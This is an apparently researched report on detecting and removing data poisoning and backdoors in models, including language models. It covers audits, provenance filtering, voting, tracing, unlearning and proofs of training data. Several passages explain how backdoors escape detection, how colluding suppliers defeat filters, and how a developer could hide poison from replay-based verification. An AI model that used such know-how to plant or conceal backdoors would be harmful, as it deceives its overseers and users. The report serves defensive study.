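A developer can also examine the model after training, which may be the only option for a customer who never sees the training data. From 2020 until its TrojAI programme ended, the US intelligence research agency IARPA had teams compete to tell backdoored models from clean ones without relying on the training data. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main methods.

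Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when there are other models to compare them with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions.

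Both methods have trouble with what the report calls natural trojans. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit this like a planted trigger, though nobody planted it. Customers benefit from knowing about such a flaw, but the flaw isn't evidence that someone poisoned the data.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. A trigger can be almost any text, an idea, or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possibilities to try. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested auditing when the auditor knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for a trigger step by step never found the planted one and instead found strings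 that worked as general jailbreaks.

A cruder method did better. The researchers put each of about 24,000 candidate strings into a set of prompts and counted how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the candidate list themselves. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could try every single token in a model's vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs. Most of the models had also been trained on data that was 10% poison, which is 400 times the share in the purchase from 20 suppliers.

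The method can also raise false alarms. In one model that sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong answer, so the planted trigger didn't stand out. Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to fool is itself suspicious. A careful customer might reject it without knowing whether anyone had poisoned it.

Ordinary performance tests only sometimes reveal poisoning. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10%, but they could detect this only by comparing the models with clean versions of them. On standard tests, the largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5%, about the same as the clean model's 58.3%.

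Questioning a model can reveal poisoning if the planted behaviour is always active. Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to models with a hidden preference for Reagan, and a judge flagged a problem every time. It also flagged a problem in an unpoisoned model 30% of the time. This kind of questioning was much less effective against a backdoored model that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

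Because neither clean data nor a clean audit can be guaranteed, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command an agent wants to run before it runs. This could stop the damage whatever the trigger is, but it leaves the backdoor in the model. Reese and colleagues say that removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal abilities is an unsolved problem. A developer who tries can't be sure that nothing remains. Retraining the model without the poisoned records would be safer, but the developer first has to identify them.

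## Can knowing who supplied the data help to find the poison?

A developer who wants to retrain without the poisoned records has to find them first, and content filters may miss them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a dataset with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones, and most of the filters found no poison.

Filters that ignore the supplier's name leave out useful evidence. An attacker usually controls only a few suppliers, so most of the poison should be in a few files. A developer who knows which records arrived together can judge each file as a whole. Signatures make this more reliable because they stop one supplier from passing off its poison as another's.

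### Leaving out one supplier at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, believed they were the first to use provenance to filter out poison before training instead of assigning blame afterwards. Their method needs some examples that the developer trusts and a reliable record of who supplied each of the others. It works like this:

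1. Group the untrusted data by supplier.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the first supplier's data.
3. Test both models on the trusted examples. If the model trained without that supplier is more accurate, discard the supplier's data for good.
4. Do the same for each of the other suppliers, using the data that is left.

An older method called Reject on Negative Impact tests records one at a time. A single record usually has too little effect to measure, and the developer has to train at least one model per record. For the purchase from 20 suppliers, that would take a million training runs. Leaving out one supplier at a time takes about 21 runs, one on all the data and one for each omitted supplier.

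Knowing the supplier matters even more if the developer has no trusted data and must test the models on data from the same suppliers, because the test will then contain poison too. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated this with 200 legitimate points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poison from the training data moved the model's dividing line between the two classes from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But the model's measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because its predictions no longer matched the poisoned points in the test. Accuracy rose to 93% when they also removed the bad supplier's points from the test, which they could identify only by provenance.

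The main experiments used trusted data and small classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The suppliers were simulated devices, and the compromised ones sent only poisoned data. In one experiment, 200 of the 1,000 training points were poisoned, which lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defence needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. That is a lot of trusted data relative to the training set. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the smallest trusted set had 90 examples and the training set had only 120. A developer with that much trusted data might do nearly as well by training on it alone.

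The next table gives the average accuracy from the first type of attack when each device contributed 50 points. Guessing would score 50%.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Leaving out suppliers | Testing single records | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.79% | 83.43% | 89.04% | 93.06% |
| 20% | 62.09% | 72.84% | 65.91% | 92.98% |
| 30% | 50.15% | 73.02% | 50.62% | 92.64% |
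| 50% | 50.00% | 83.25% | 50.00% | 92.47% |
| 70% | 50.00% | 56.29% | 50.00% | 91.36% |

With 10% of the devices compromised, the defence did worse than no defence, though the two were practically level with 70 points per device. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that false alarms can be very damaging, since each one throws away everything an honest device sent.

Baracaldo and colleagues write that neither defence improves accuracy once half or more of the devices are compromised. They base this on a test with 100 points per device, but their results for 10, 50 and 70 points all show large gains when 50% of devices are compromised. The 83.25% in the table at that level is also puzzling because it is better than the result at 20%, and the method should get weaker as more of the data is poisoned. It seems safest to rely on the defence only when most suppliers are honest.

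Published tests of this method on language models are hard to find. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still listed combining trusted sources with provenance tracking as a direction for future work. It also noted that developers would have to make sure the trusted sources were reliable, and that high-quality data is scarce.

In the purchase from 20 suppliers, the method would probably keep Supplier 14's data. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, but the 250 backdoor records have no effect unless the trigger appears. If the developer leaves out Supplier 14's data, the model loses 49,750 good answers as well as the poison, so its accuracy on trusted questions will more likely fall than rise. Questions containing the trigger would expose the backdoor, but the developer doesn't know the trigger.

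### What the theory promises

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, give a mathematical reason for keeping each supplier's data separate. They start from a known limit on learning from pooled data. If an attacker can corrupt a fraction α of the examples, no learning method can guarantee an error below 2α, however much data there is.

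The factor of two comes from the attacker's ability to make two rules look equally good. Suppose two rules for sorting emails disagree about 30% of emails. The attacker relabels half of the examples where they disagree, or 15% of the dataset, so that each rule now fits half of the disputed examples. The labels no longer indicate which rule is right, and if the learner picks the wrong one, it will misclassify 30% of emails.

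Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid this limit if the data comes in separate files and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. As the files grow, the learner's error approaches that of the best available model. This holds even if the attacker knows the learning method, rewrites its files completely and coordinates the changes across them. Such an attacker is stronger than the one Baracaldo and colleagues considered.

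The learner compares every pair of files by their discrepancy. For files A and B, this is

d(A, B) = the largest value of |error of h on A − error of h on B|

over all the models h that it could learn. It trusts a file if the file is close to at least half of the others. Fewer than half are corrupted, so any trusted file must be close to at least one honest file and can't do much harm to average accuracy. The learner then merges the trusted files and trains on them.

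If there are k honest files with m examples each, and α is now the fraction of files that are corrupted, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(km) + α/√m

For 20 files of 50,000 records each, with one file corrupted, this comes to about 0.0012. For a single honest file, it would be 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. The formula omits constants and logarithms, so these figures aren't error rates, but the comparison suggests that a developer can gain from using all 20 suppliers even if one is malicious.

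The guarantee disappears if the developer merges the files before checking them, as is common. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that for any method that ignores who supplied what, some attack has more than a 5% chance of pushing the error above α/(8(1 − α)). With three corrupted suppliers out of 20, that threshold is about 2.2%, and collecting more data doesn't lower it. The attacker is no stronger than before, so the protection comes entirely from knowing which records came from the same supplier.

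The theory also assumes that all honest suppliers draw examples from the same distribution and supply equal amounts. Real suppliers often specialise. If 18 sell general instructions, one sells medical questions and one sells poison, the honest medical supplier may look as odd as the malicious one. Each supplier must also provide plenty of data, because adding suppliers may not reduce the harm if the share of corrupted ones stays the same. The result would therefore be of little help with a forum where a million users each wrote one post.

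If more than half of the suppliers might be corrupted, the developer needs some trusted data. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) measured how much each supplier's data differed from a small trusted set and gave the more similar data more weight in training. In their experiments, this worked better than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried.

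Both methods, however, measure average error, which Supplier 14's backdoor barely affects. Changing 250 of 50,000 records changes any model's error on the file by at most half a percentage point. Honest files could easily differ by that much by chance, especially since the discrepancy is the largest difference over all possible models, so Supplier 14 would probably count as trusted. The guarantee would still hold, because a model that fails only on inputs containing a rare trigger can have nearly perfect average accuracy.

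### Letting the suppliers vote

Voting can protect individual answers, including answers to inputs that contain a trigger. In Levine and Feizi (2020), *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the developer splits the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

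Levine and Feizi assigned records to parts by hashing each record. With 20 models, this would help little against Supplier 14, because hashing would scatter the 250 poisoned records across all of them. But the same reasoning works if the developer trains one model per supplier. All the poison from Supplier 14 then ends up in one model, and the guarantee is based on the number of corrupted suppliers instead of the number of corrupted records.

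Suppose that 14 of the 20 models classify an email as safe and six classify it as dangerous. Each corrupted supplier can move one vote from the majority to the minority, which narrows the gap by two. Three corrupted suppliers could change the result to 11 to 9, so "safe" would still win. A fourth could produce a tie. In general, the number of corrupted suppliers that an answer can withstand is about half the gap between the top two answers:

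r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

In this example r is four, but the developer should count on only three unless ties go to the original winner. Levine and Feizi call this number a certificate. It certifies that a particular answer would stay the same, but it doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether any of the data is poisoned.

This protection lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on 50,000 small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST). The last column gives the number of training images that could be inserted or deleted while the vote stayed correct for at least half of the test images.

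| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none, as fewer than half were correct |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |

A model can learn something useful about digits from just a few dozen examples. Photos are harder, and beyond a certain point adding models weakened the protection as well as the accuracy, because the models agreed less often. Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels, because all the models can then learn from the unlabelled images. In that case, the vote of 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 was right 89.02% of the time. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proposes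 a variant in which each part of the data is used to train several models, which allows a more precise count of the votes that an attacker could change.

Voting is the only method discussed so far that gives a guarantee against Supplier 14's backdoor. The model trained on that supplier's file may respond to the trigger every time, but it casts only one of the 20 votes, and the other 19 models were trained on data without the trigger. The backdoor therefore can't change the result when the vote is lopsided.

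It is less clear how this would work for a chatbot. Twenty models asked to explain a gearbox would write 20 different answers, so there would be no majority. They could vote on narrower questions, such as whether an agent should run a particular command, but the developer would have to run 20 models for each decision. If the suppliers specialise, models trained on their data would also learn different things, so large majorities might be rare even without an attack. And if all 20 models started from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

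Voting also doesn't find the poison. A developer might notice that Supplier 14's model gives different outputs from the others whenever a certain phrase appears, and investigate. But the vote could work perfectly for years while the 250 records stayed in the dataset.

### One attacker, many suppliers

Suppose that a single company owns Suppliers 3, 7, 11, 14 and 18. Each has its own name, key and valid signature. Together they can turn a vote of 14 to 6 into one of 9 to 11. If the company owned 11 or more of the 20 suppliers, it would control the majority, and the theoretical guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues would no longer hold. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

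An attacker who controls just two suppliers can defeat a search that leaves out one supplier's data at a time. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) showed in *UTrace* that, in an idealised setting, this method fails completely if both suppliers' files contain the same poison. When the developer leaves out one file, the copy in the other keeps the attack working, so neither supplier seems to matter. Baracaldo and colleagues had left collusion between suppliers for future work.

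Honest suppliers can cause the same problem by accident. Two of the 20 might buy records from the same freelance writer or collect posts from the same motoring forum. The developer would count them as independent even though one poisoner could poison the data from both. Good lineage records would let the developer group the data by its original source instead of its seller. But the supplier writes those records, and a malicious one would presumably leave out that it shares an owner with four others.

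Buyers of data can probably manage the risk of false identities. An attacker would need time and money to set up five companies that can each pass a buyer's checks, sign contracts and deliver 50,000 mostly good records. A buyer can look up directors and bank accounts, and limit how much it buys from new companies. A signature helps only indirectly, by tying each file to a company the buyer can investigate.

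The Pravda network's hundreds of domains suggest that identities on the web are very easy to obtain. Graf and colleagues studied an attack that plants text on many pages across unrelated websites. If the developer treated each domain as a supplier, the attacker would appear as many suppliers, most of which also provided plenty of honest text. Grouping by domain would still limit an attacker who controlled only one or two sites, but it can't guarantee that fewer than half of the groups are corrupted.

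### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Provenance becomes more useful once a model has misbehaved, because the developer then has an example of what the poison does. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to trace a single wrong answer to the training records that caused it. Suppose that a classifier has mistaken a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. The method has four steps:

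1. For each training record, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot that record.
2. Sort the records into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster, by training it to give every class equal probability on those records while it keeps its answers on the rest.
4. Show the copy the stop sign again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the forgotten cluster was innocent and can be set aside.

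The process repeats with the remaining records until it can't rule out any more. In tests with several attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours, and the datasets included one with 1.3 million images. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates each record's effect separately, scored below 69% on a small dataset and was still running after 15 days on the large one.

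Shan and colleagues were concerned about false accusations and suggested combining the method with provenance logs, which can show who supplied the suspect records. Investigators can also use the suppliers' names to correct some of the method's mistakes. If the method performed as well on the purchase from 20 suppliers, it would flag about 246 records. Of these, 242 would be poisoned and all from Supplier 14, while the four innocent ones would probably be scattered among the other suppliers, so it would be fairly obvious whom to investigate.

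It might not perform as well, though. In the tests, an attacker who could also change labels normally poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than in the purchase. None of the experiments involved a language model.

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to identify the supplier directly. It compares the direction in which each record pushed the model's parameters during training with the direction that would make the bad answer more likely. The more closely the two directions agree, the higher the record's score. A supplier's score is the average score of its top records, usually the top 32. Averaging over the supplier's whole file would hide a small amount of poison. Supplier 14's file, for instance, has 199 harmless records for every poisoned one.

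This approach also copes better with collusion, because a record's score doesn't depend on whether another supplier has a copy of it. Rose and colleagues tested it with ten suppliers, of which one to four were malicious. They set the threshold for an accusation so that ordinary mistakes by the model would rarely lead to one. The table shows the share of malicious suppliers that UTrace caught in their tests on CIFAR-10:

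| Attack | One malicious supplier | Four malicious suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch and wrong labels (BadNets) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one kind of image (Subpopulation) | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Tiny changes to images, correct labels (Witches' Brew) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Tiny changes to images, correct labels (Sleeper Agent) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The last two attacks are hard to trace because the poisoned images look normal and have the right labels. Even so, the supplier at the top of UTrace's ranking was always malicious in the Witches' Brew tests, though its score was often too low to justify an accusation. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which file to inspect first.

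The only text in these experiments was film reviews, which a model had to classify as positive or negative. UTrace caught 81% of the malicious suppliers in one attack that used a writing style as its trigger, compared with 5% for a method that made the model forget one supplier at a time. This is encouraging, but classifying reviews is much simpler than the work of a chatbot or an agent. The developer must also have saved intermediate versions of the model and information about each record's effect. The trace may fail if none of the saved versions comes from the stage when the model learned the backdoor.

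Both methods also need somebody to notice and report a bad answer, so they cannot trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports the answer is honest, and note that a malicious customer could otherwise try to frame an innocent supplier.

### Finding other affected models

Once the developer has identified Supplier 14's file as the source, it should find out which other models trained on that file. If every model has a signed manifest that lists its datasets, the developer can simply search the manifests for the root of Supplier 14's Merkle tree, but many models have no such manifest.

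*Datasig*, a prototype program from the security company Trail of Bits, offers a partial substitute. It makes short fingerprints of datasets. Unlike ordinary hashes, these fingerprints can be used to estimate how much two datasets overlap, without access to either of them.

The program uses a technique called MinHash. In its standard form, a program runs every record through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with, say, 400 different functions, and the 400 smallest results are the fingerprint. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest result equals

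J = records in both datasets / records in either dataset

The share of matching results therefore estimates J. Trail of Bits puts the error at about 5% or less with 400 functions. When it compared a set of handwritten digits with half of that set, the true overlap was 50% and the estimate was 52.5%.

Suppose another developer bought Supplier 14's file as part of a different purchase of a million records and published only a fingerprint. The file makes up 5% of that dataset, so about 20 of the 400 results should match, which is probably enough to notice. But if the other developer had only the 250 poisoned records, J would be 0.025%, and the chance of no match would be about 90%. So fingerprints are better for recognising a large dataset that has turned out to be bad than for finding a small amount of poison.

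Fingerprint comparisons also count only identical records. If the other developer had a language model rewrite Supplier 14's answers before training, the fingerprints wouldn't match, even though some kinds of poison can survive rewriting. Somebody must also compute the fingerprint from the data the model actually trained on, preferably before anyone has a reason to lie about the data.

### Removing the poison

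The most reliable repair is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, but this works only if the developer finds enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Retraining failed to remove the harm even when the researchers had found and removed 80% of the manipulated records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the remaining poison puts the trigger back into the new model.

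A supplier record can solve this problem by letting the developer leave out Supplier 14's whole file instead of finding all 250 poisoned records. The developer loses 49,750 good records, about 5% of the purchase, but gets rid of any poison the tracing method missed. For this to work, the developer must know exactly which records came from Supplier 14, and no other supplier can have sold copies of the poison. This may be the best practical argument for keeping signed records of who supplied what.

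Retraining takes little computing power for a small fine-tuned model but an enormous amount for a large pretrained one, so researchers have developed faster methods, called machine unlearning, that try to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training.

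None of the methods removed the poison completely, and their success depended on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But further training usually failed against attacks that targeted particular inputs. Another method, which is meant to reverse the training steps on the poisoned records, reduced the classifier's performance in the accuracy test to the level of random guessing.

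Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why repairing a poisoned model can fail. Poisoned records seem to move the model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. They also seem to move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data wouldn't undo the change. The evidence for both reasons comes from much simpler models, so they are still hypotheses for large ones.

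The same experiments give a reason to be careful about a developer's claim to have removed poison. A standard test for unlearning checks whether an outsider can still tell that a record was in the training data, and most of the eight methods did well on it. For a more sensitive test, Pawelczyk and colleagues had added faint random noise to some training examples, and they found traces of that noise in the model after every method.

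Other results are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that weakens the parameters that matter most to the bad records, could remove a simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. In the earlier tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the same method failed against other attacks even when all the poison had been identified. Schoepf and Foster improved the method, reducing the average loss in model accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) combines tracing and unlearning. But *MUBox* (2025), which compared many unlearning methods, again found that their success against poison varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting.

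An attacker can also plan for the removal of data from a trained model. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison designed to make unlearning take more time and computing power. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants two sets of records that cancel each other out, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete one set, perhaps on privacy grounds, and the other set takes effect. A developer that knows who supplied the records could respond by removing everything from that supplier, which would defeat the attack unless the two sets came from different suppliers.

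Removing a supplier's data also requires an accurate list of what the model trained on. If an employee had copied some of Supplier 14's records into a file that no manifest lists, the developer could retrain without the data listed under Supplier 14 and publish a correct account of what it removed, and the new model could still have the backdoor.

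## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

An unlisted file can go unnoticed because a model's manifest is only the developer's own statement. The developer signs one hash for the dataset and another for the finished model, and neither hash depends on the other. A dishonest developer could show the hospital 20 valid supplier signatures and train on different data. It could also train on everything it declared plus a few hundred undeclared records, which would probably be harder to detect.

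A proof of training data is evidence that a model was trained on the data its developer declares, in a form an outsider can check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They want a test that nearly always accepts a true account of the training data and nearly always rejects a false one, even if the developer can use plenty of computing power to forge it.

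The obvious test is to repeat the training and compare the results, but this takes as much computing power as the original run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing it routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Also, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, two models trained on the same data in the same order can end up with different parameters if they train on different types of graphics processor. The auditor therefore has to allow some margin of error, and forgers have exploited that margin to defeat earlier methods.

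### Testing saved versions of the model

Choi and colleagues ask the developer to hand over the training data in order, the code and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor then uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For each record, the auditor calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 3.0 on held-out records and 2.8 on this one, the memorisation is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to a billion parameters, memorisation was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the data, and then faded. So if a developer claims that a batch of forum posts went into the seventh stage of training, memorisation of those posts should jump at the seventh checkpoint.

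This test works even if the auditor looks at only 1% of the data, which adds about 1.3% to the cost of training. It detects made-up checkpoints, and it could usually detect when a developer had left out as little as 5% of the declared data in a stage.

A cleverer forger might train on secret data first and then look for a harmless dataset that would have produced the same model. Choi and colleagues make this much harder by deriving the model's starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset gives a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

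The method is weak at detecting data that the developer added without declaring it, because the auditor can't measure memorisation of a record they haven't seen. They can retrain one stage from its checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. In the experiments, this revealed additions of 5% when the extra data was computer code and the declared data was ordinary web text. But retraining every stage means repeating the whole run. The GPT-2 run had 18 stages, so an auditor who retrained two of them at random would have a one in nine chance of picking a particular stage.

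A large addition also makes the parameters move further than usual, so the auditor knows where to look. The developer can hide this by leaving out some declared data in the same stage. A small addition may not show at all. If the developer trained on the million purchased records in 18 equal stages, adding 250 secret records to one stage would increase that stage's data by about 0.45%, a tenth of the smallest addition in the experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

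### Proofs that keep the data secret

These tests also require the developer to show the auditor its data and its model, which many companies would refuse to do. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can instead convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash with added randomness. It prevents the developer from changing the data later, but doesn't reveal the data. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to models made of decision trees. Under its definition, anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the model under the stated training procedure.

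A guarantee like this covers data that was added as well as data that was left out, because every calculation has to follow from the committed data. Proving billions of calculations, however, takes a lot of computation. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes an attractive design in which a bank publishes a commitment to its authorised records, and an auditor can then check both the training and how much the training data overlaps with those records. But it works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model.

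Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, make the problem smaller by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains just a small add-on. In outline, their procedure works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the dataset, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training rules.
2. For every training step, the developer proves that the records came from the tree, that the calculation followed the rules, and that the new parameters follow from the previous ones.
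3. A program combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

The combined proof covers every step from the starting model to the finished one, so the developer could not have slipped in an undeclared record. It can also show that the data met a quota. In one test, the developer proved that medical records stayed under 5% of each pass through the data. Every entry in the tree can include its source, so a developer could presumably prove in the same way that no supplier provided more than 5% of the training data.

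Proving each training step took 16.8 seconds with a small add-on (LoRA rank 8) and texts of 2,048 tokens, and 31.2 seconds with an add-on of twice the rank. The customer could check the final proof, which was about four megabytes, in under 0.2 seconds. At the 64 records per step that Akgül and colleagues used, the million purchased records would need 15,625 steps, which would take the developer about three days to prove one after another with the smaller add-on. The proof also requires rounded arithmetic, which made the model very slightly worse at predicting text.

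That seems practical for a hospital's model, but the proof covers only the add-on. Akgül and colleagues consider that it still takes a lot of computation to prove training that changes all of a model's parameters, as pretraining does. Their proof takes the starting model as given and identifies it only by its hash, so a backdoor from pretraining would already be in the model before the first proven step.

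In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a description of each approved dataset, including the root of a tree over its records. The provider fine-tunes a model on the dataset. For each layer, it then multiplies the changes in the parameters by numbers derived from the signed description and adds up the results to get a fingerprint. Each answer from the model comes with a proof that the signature is valid, that the provider calculated the changes and fingerprints correctly, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, and generating it takes less than a second.

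This scheme takes much less computation, but it seems to prove much less. None of the relations that Namazi and colleagues list involves training, although they write that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. A provider that held the hospital's signed description could fine-tune on other data, calculate the differences, multiply them by the same list of numbers and get fingerprints that are just as correct. It is hard to see which part of the proof would then fail. The scheme does show that the provider had an approved dataset and committed to a particular model. It assumes that the authority approves only genuine data, so it offers no protection if the hospital signs a poisoned file.

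### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that is out of reach of the computer's owner. The processor can sign a hash of the program so an outsider can confirm which code ran. If that program is the training code, the developer no longer has to prove each calculation mathematically. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, using an enclave to protect the selection of training records and the software that recorded each step added only 3% to 6% to the running time.

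The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate the processor, and trust that nobody has broken into the protected area. Namazi and colleagues list both as reasons to avoid this approach. Attackers have extracted secrets from such areas by measuring side effects such as timing. Akgül and colleagues use the hardware only alongside their proofs, and add that enclaves alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. A program that hashes every file as it loads it could at least report what it received, but, like Nikon's camera with the picture of the pug, it couldn't detect what happened outside the device.

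### A signed record of every training step

The most practical scheme so far for larger models is probably the one that Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, released in September 2026. They wanted researchers to be able to show that a new method really was better and that the model hadn't trained on the test questions. The same evidence bears on secret additions of poison. A recording program runs on the developer's computer next to the training program and does the following at every step:

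1. It records a hash of the data for this step, and short summaries of the model's parameters and of the optimiser's state. (The optimiser is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each parameter, and it keeps running averages from earlier steps.)
2. After the step, it records the new summaries.
3. It derives a random number from these entries and a secret. With a probability of 1%, the number selects the step for replay.
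4. If so, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the step with the declared data and the declared training code, and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, together with a hash of the previous entry, using a key that it never uses again.

The order matters because the developer commits to the result of a step before anyone knows whether the program will replay it. If the developer declares 64 records but trains on 65, the hash covers only the 64, so a replay gives different parameters and the certificate fails. The entries also form a chain, with each step starting where the last one ended, so the developer can't edit or remove an entry later.

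Storing a full copy of a model at every step would be too slow, so the program uses what Liu and Sharma call a sketch. The program multiplies the parameters by a fixed set of random directions, which reduces each row of numbers to a much shorter one, and hashes the result. Anyone who has the finished model can compute its sketch and look for it in the chain. A developer can't easily alter a model without changing its sketch. With 99 directions, a change that leaves the sketch intact has to alter at least 100 numbers in the same row, in the right proportions.

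The chain also holds a short hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length. To check whether a text was in the training data, an auditor hashes it in the same way and searches the chain. The presence or absence of a match indicates whether the developer used the text. Liu and Sharma emphasise that the method can indicate a text wasn't used, which memorisation tests can't do.

They tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion parameters. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training it without the system. This overhead is much lower than that of zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs, though the largest model tested is still small compared with the leading commercial models.

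### How often replay catches a false step

If the program replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching a developer who made k false steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1% and ten false steps, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The next table gives other cases.

| False steps | Caught if 1% of steps are replayed | Caught if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
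| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | more than 99.9% |

Liu and Sharma report that they catch every meaningful amount of poisoning with near certainty while replaying 1% of steps. But their tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the training run, which produces many false steps. A developer who wanted to avoid detection would concentrate it in as few steps as possible. The 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, and a single step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used 491,520. All the poison would fit into one step of that size, and the developer would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. The experiments don't show whether the backdoor would survive the rest of the training, because Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random.

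The guarantee that Liu and Sharma actually prove is much weaker than the table. To save space, a replay compares the sketch, the optimiser's state and only one randomly chosen parameter. The sketch's directions are public, so a developer could in theory craft a change to the parameters that the sketch doesn't register. Only the single parameter could then give it away, and it would do so only if it happened to be one of those the developer had changed. In the worst case, the chance of catching a false step is therefore only

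p × g / N

where g is the smallest number of parameters that such a change can alter and N is the number of parameters in the model. With p at 1%, g at 100 and N at 2 billion, that is one in 2 billion. Ten false steps would raise it to about one in 200 million, compared with the 10% from the simple calculation.

Merely training on extra records would fall far short of this worst case. It changes nearly all the parameters and the optimiser's state, so a replay would almost certainly expose it and the table should be about right. The bound matters for a developer who edits the parameters directly. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, searching for a change that would alter its behaviour on chosen texts without changing the sketch. They found none that had a meaningful effect and escaped detection. This is encouraging, but a better attack might still succeed.

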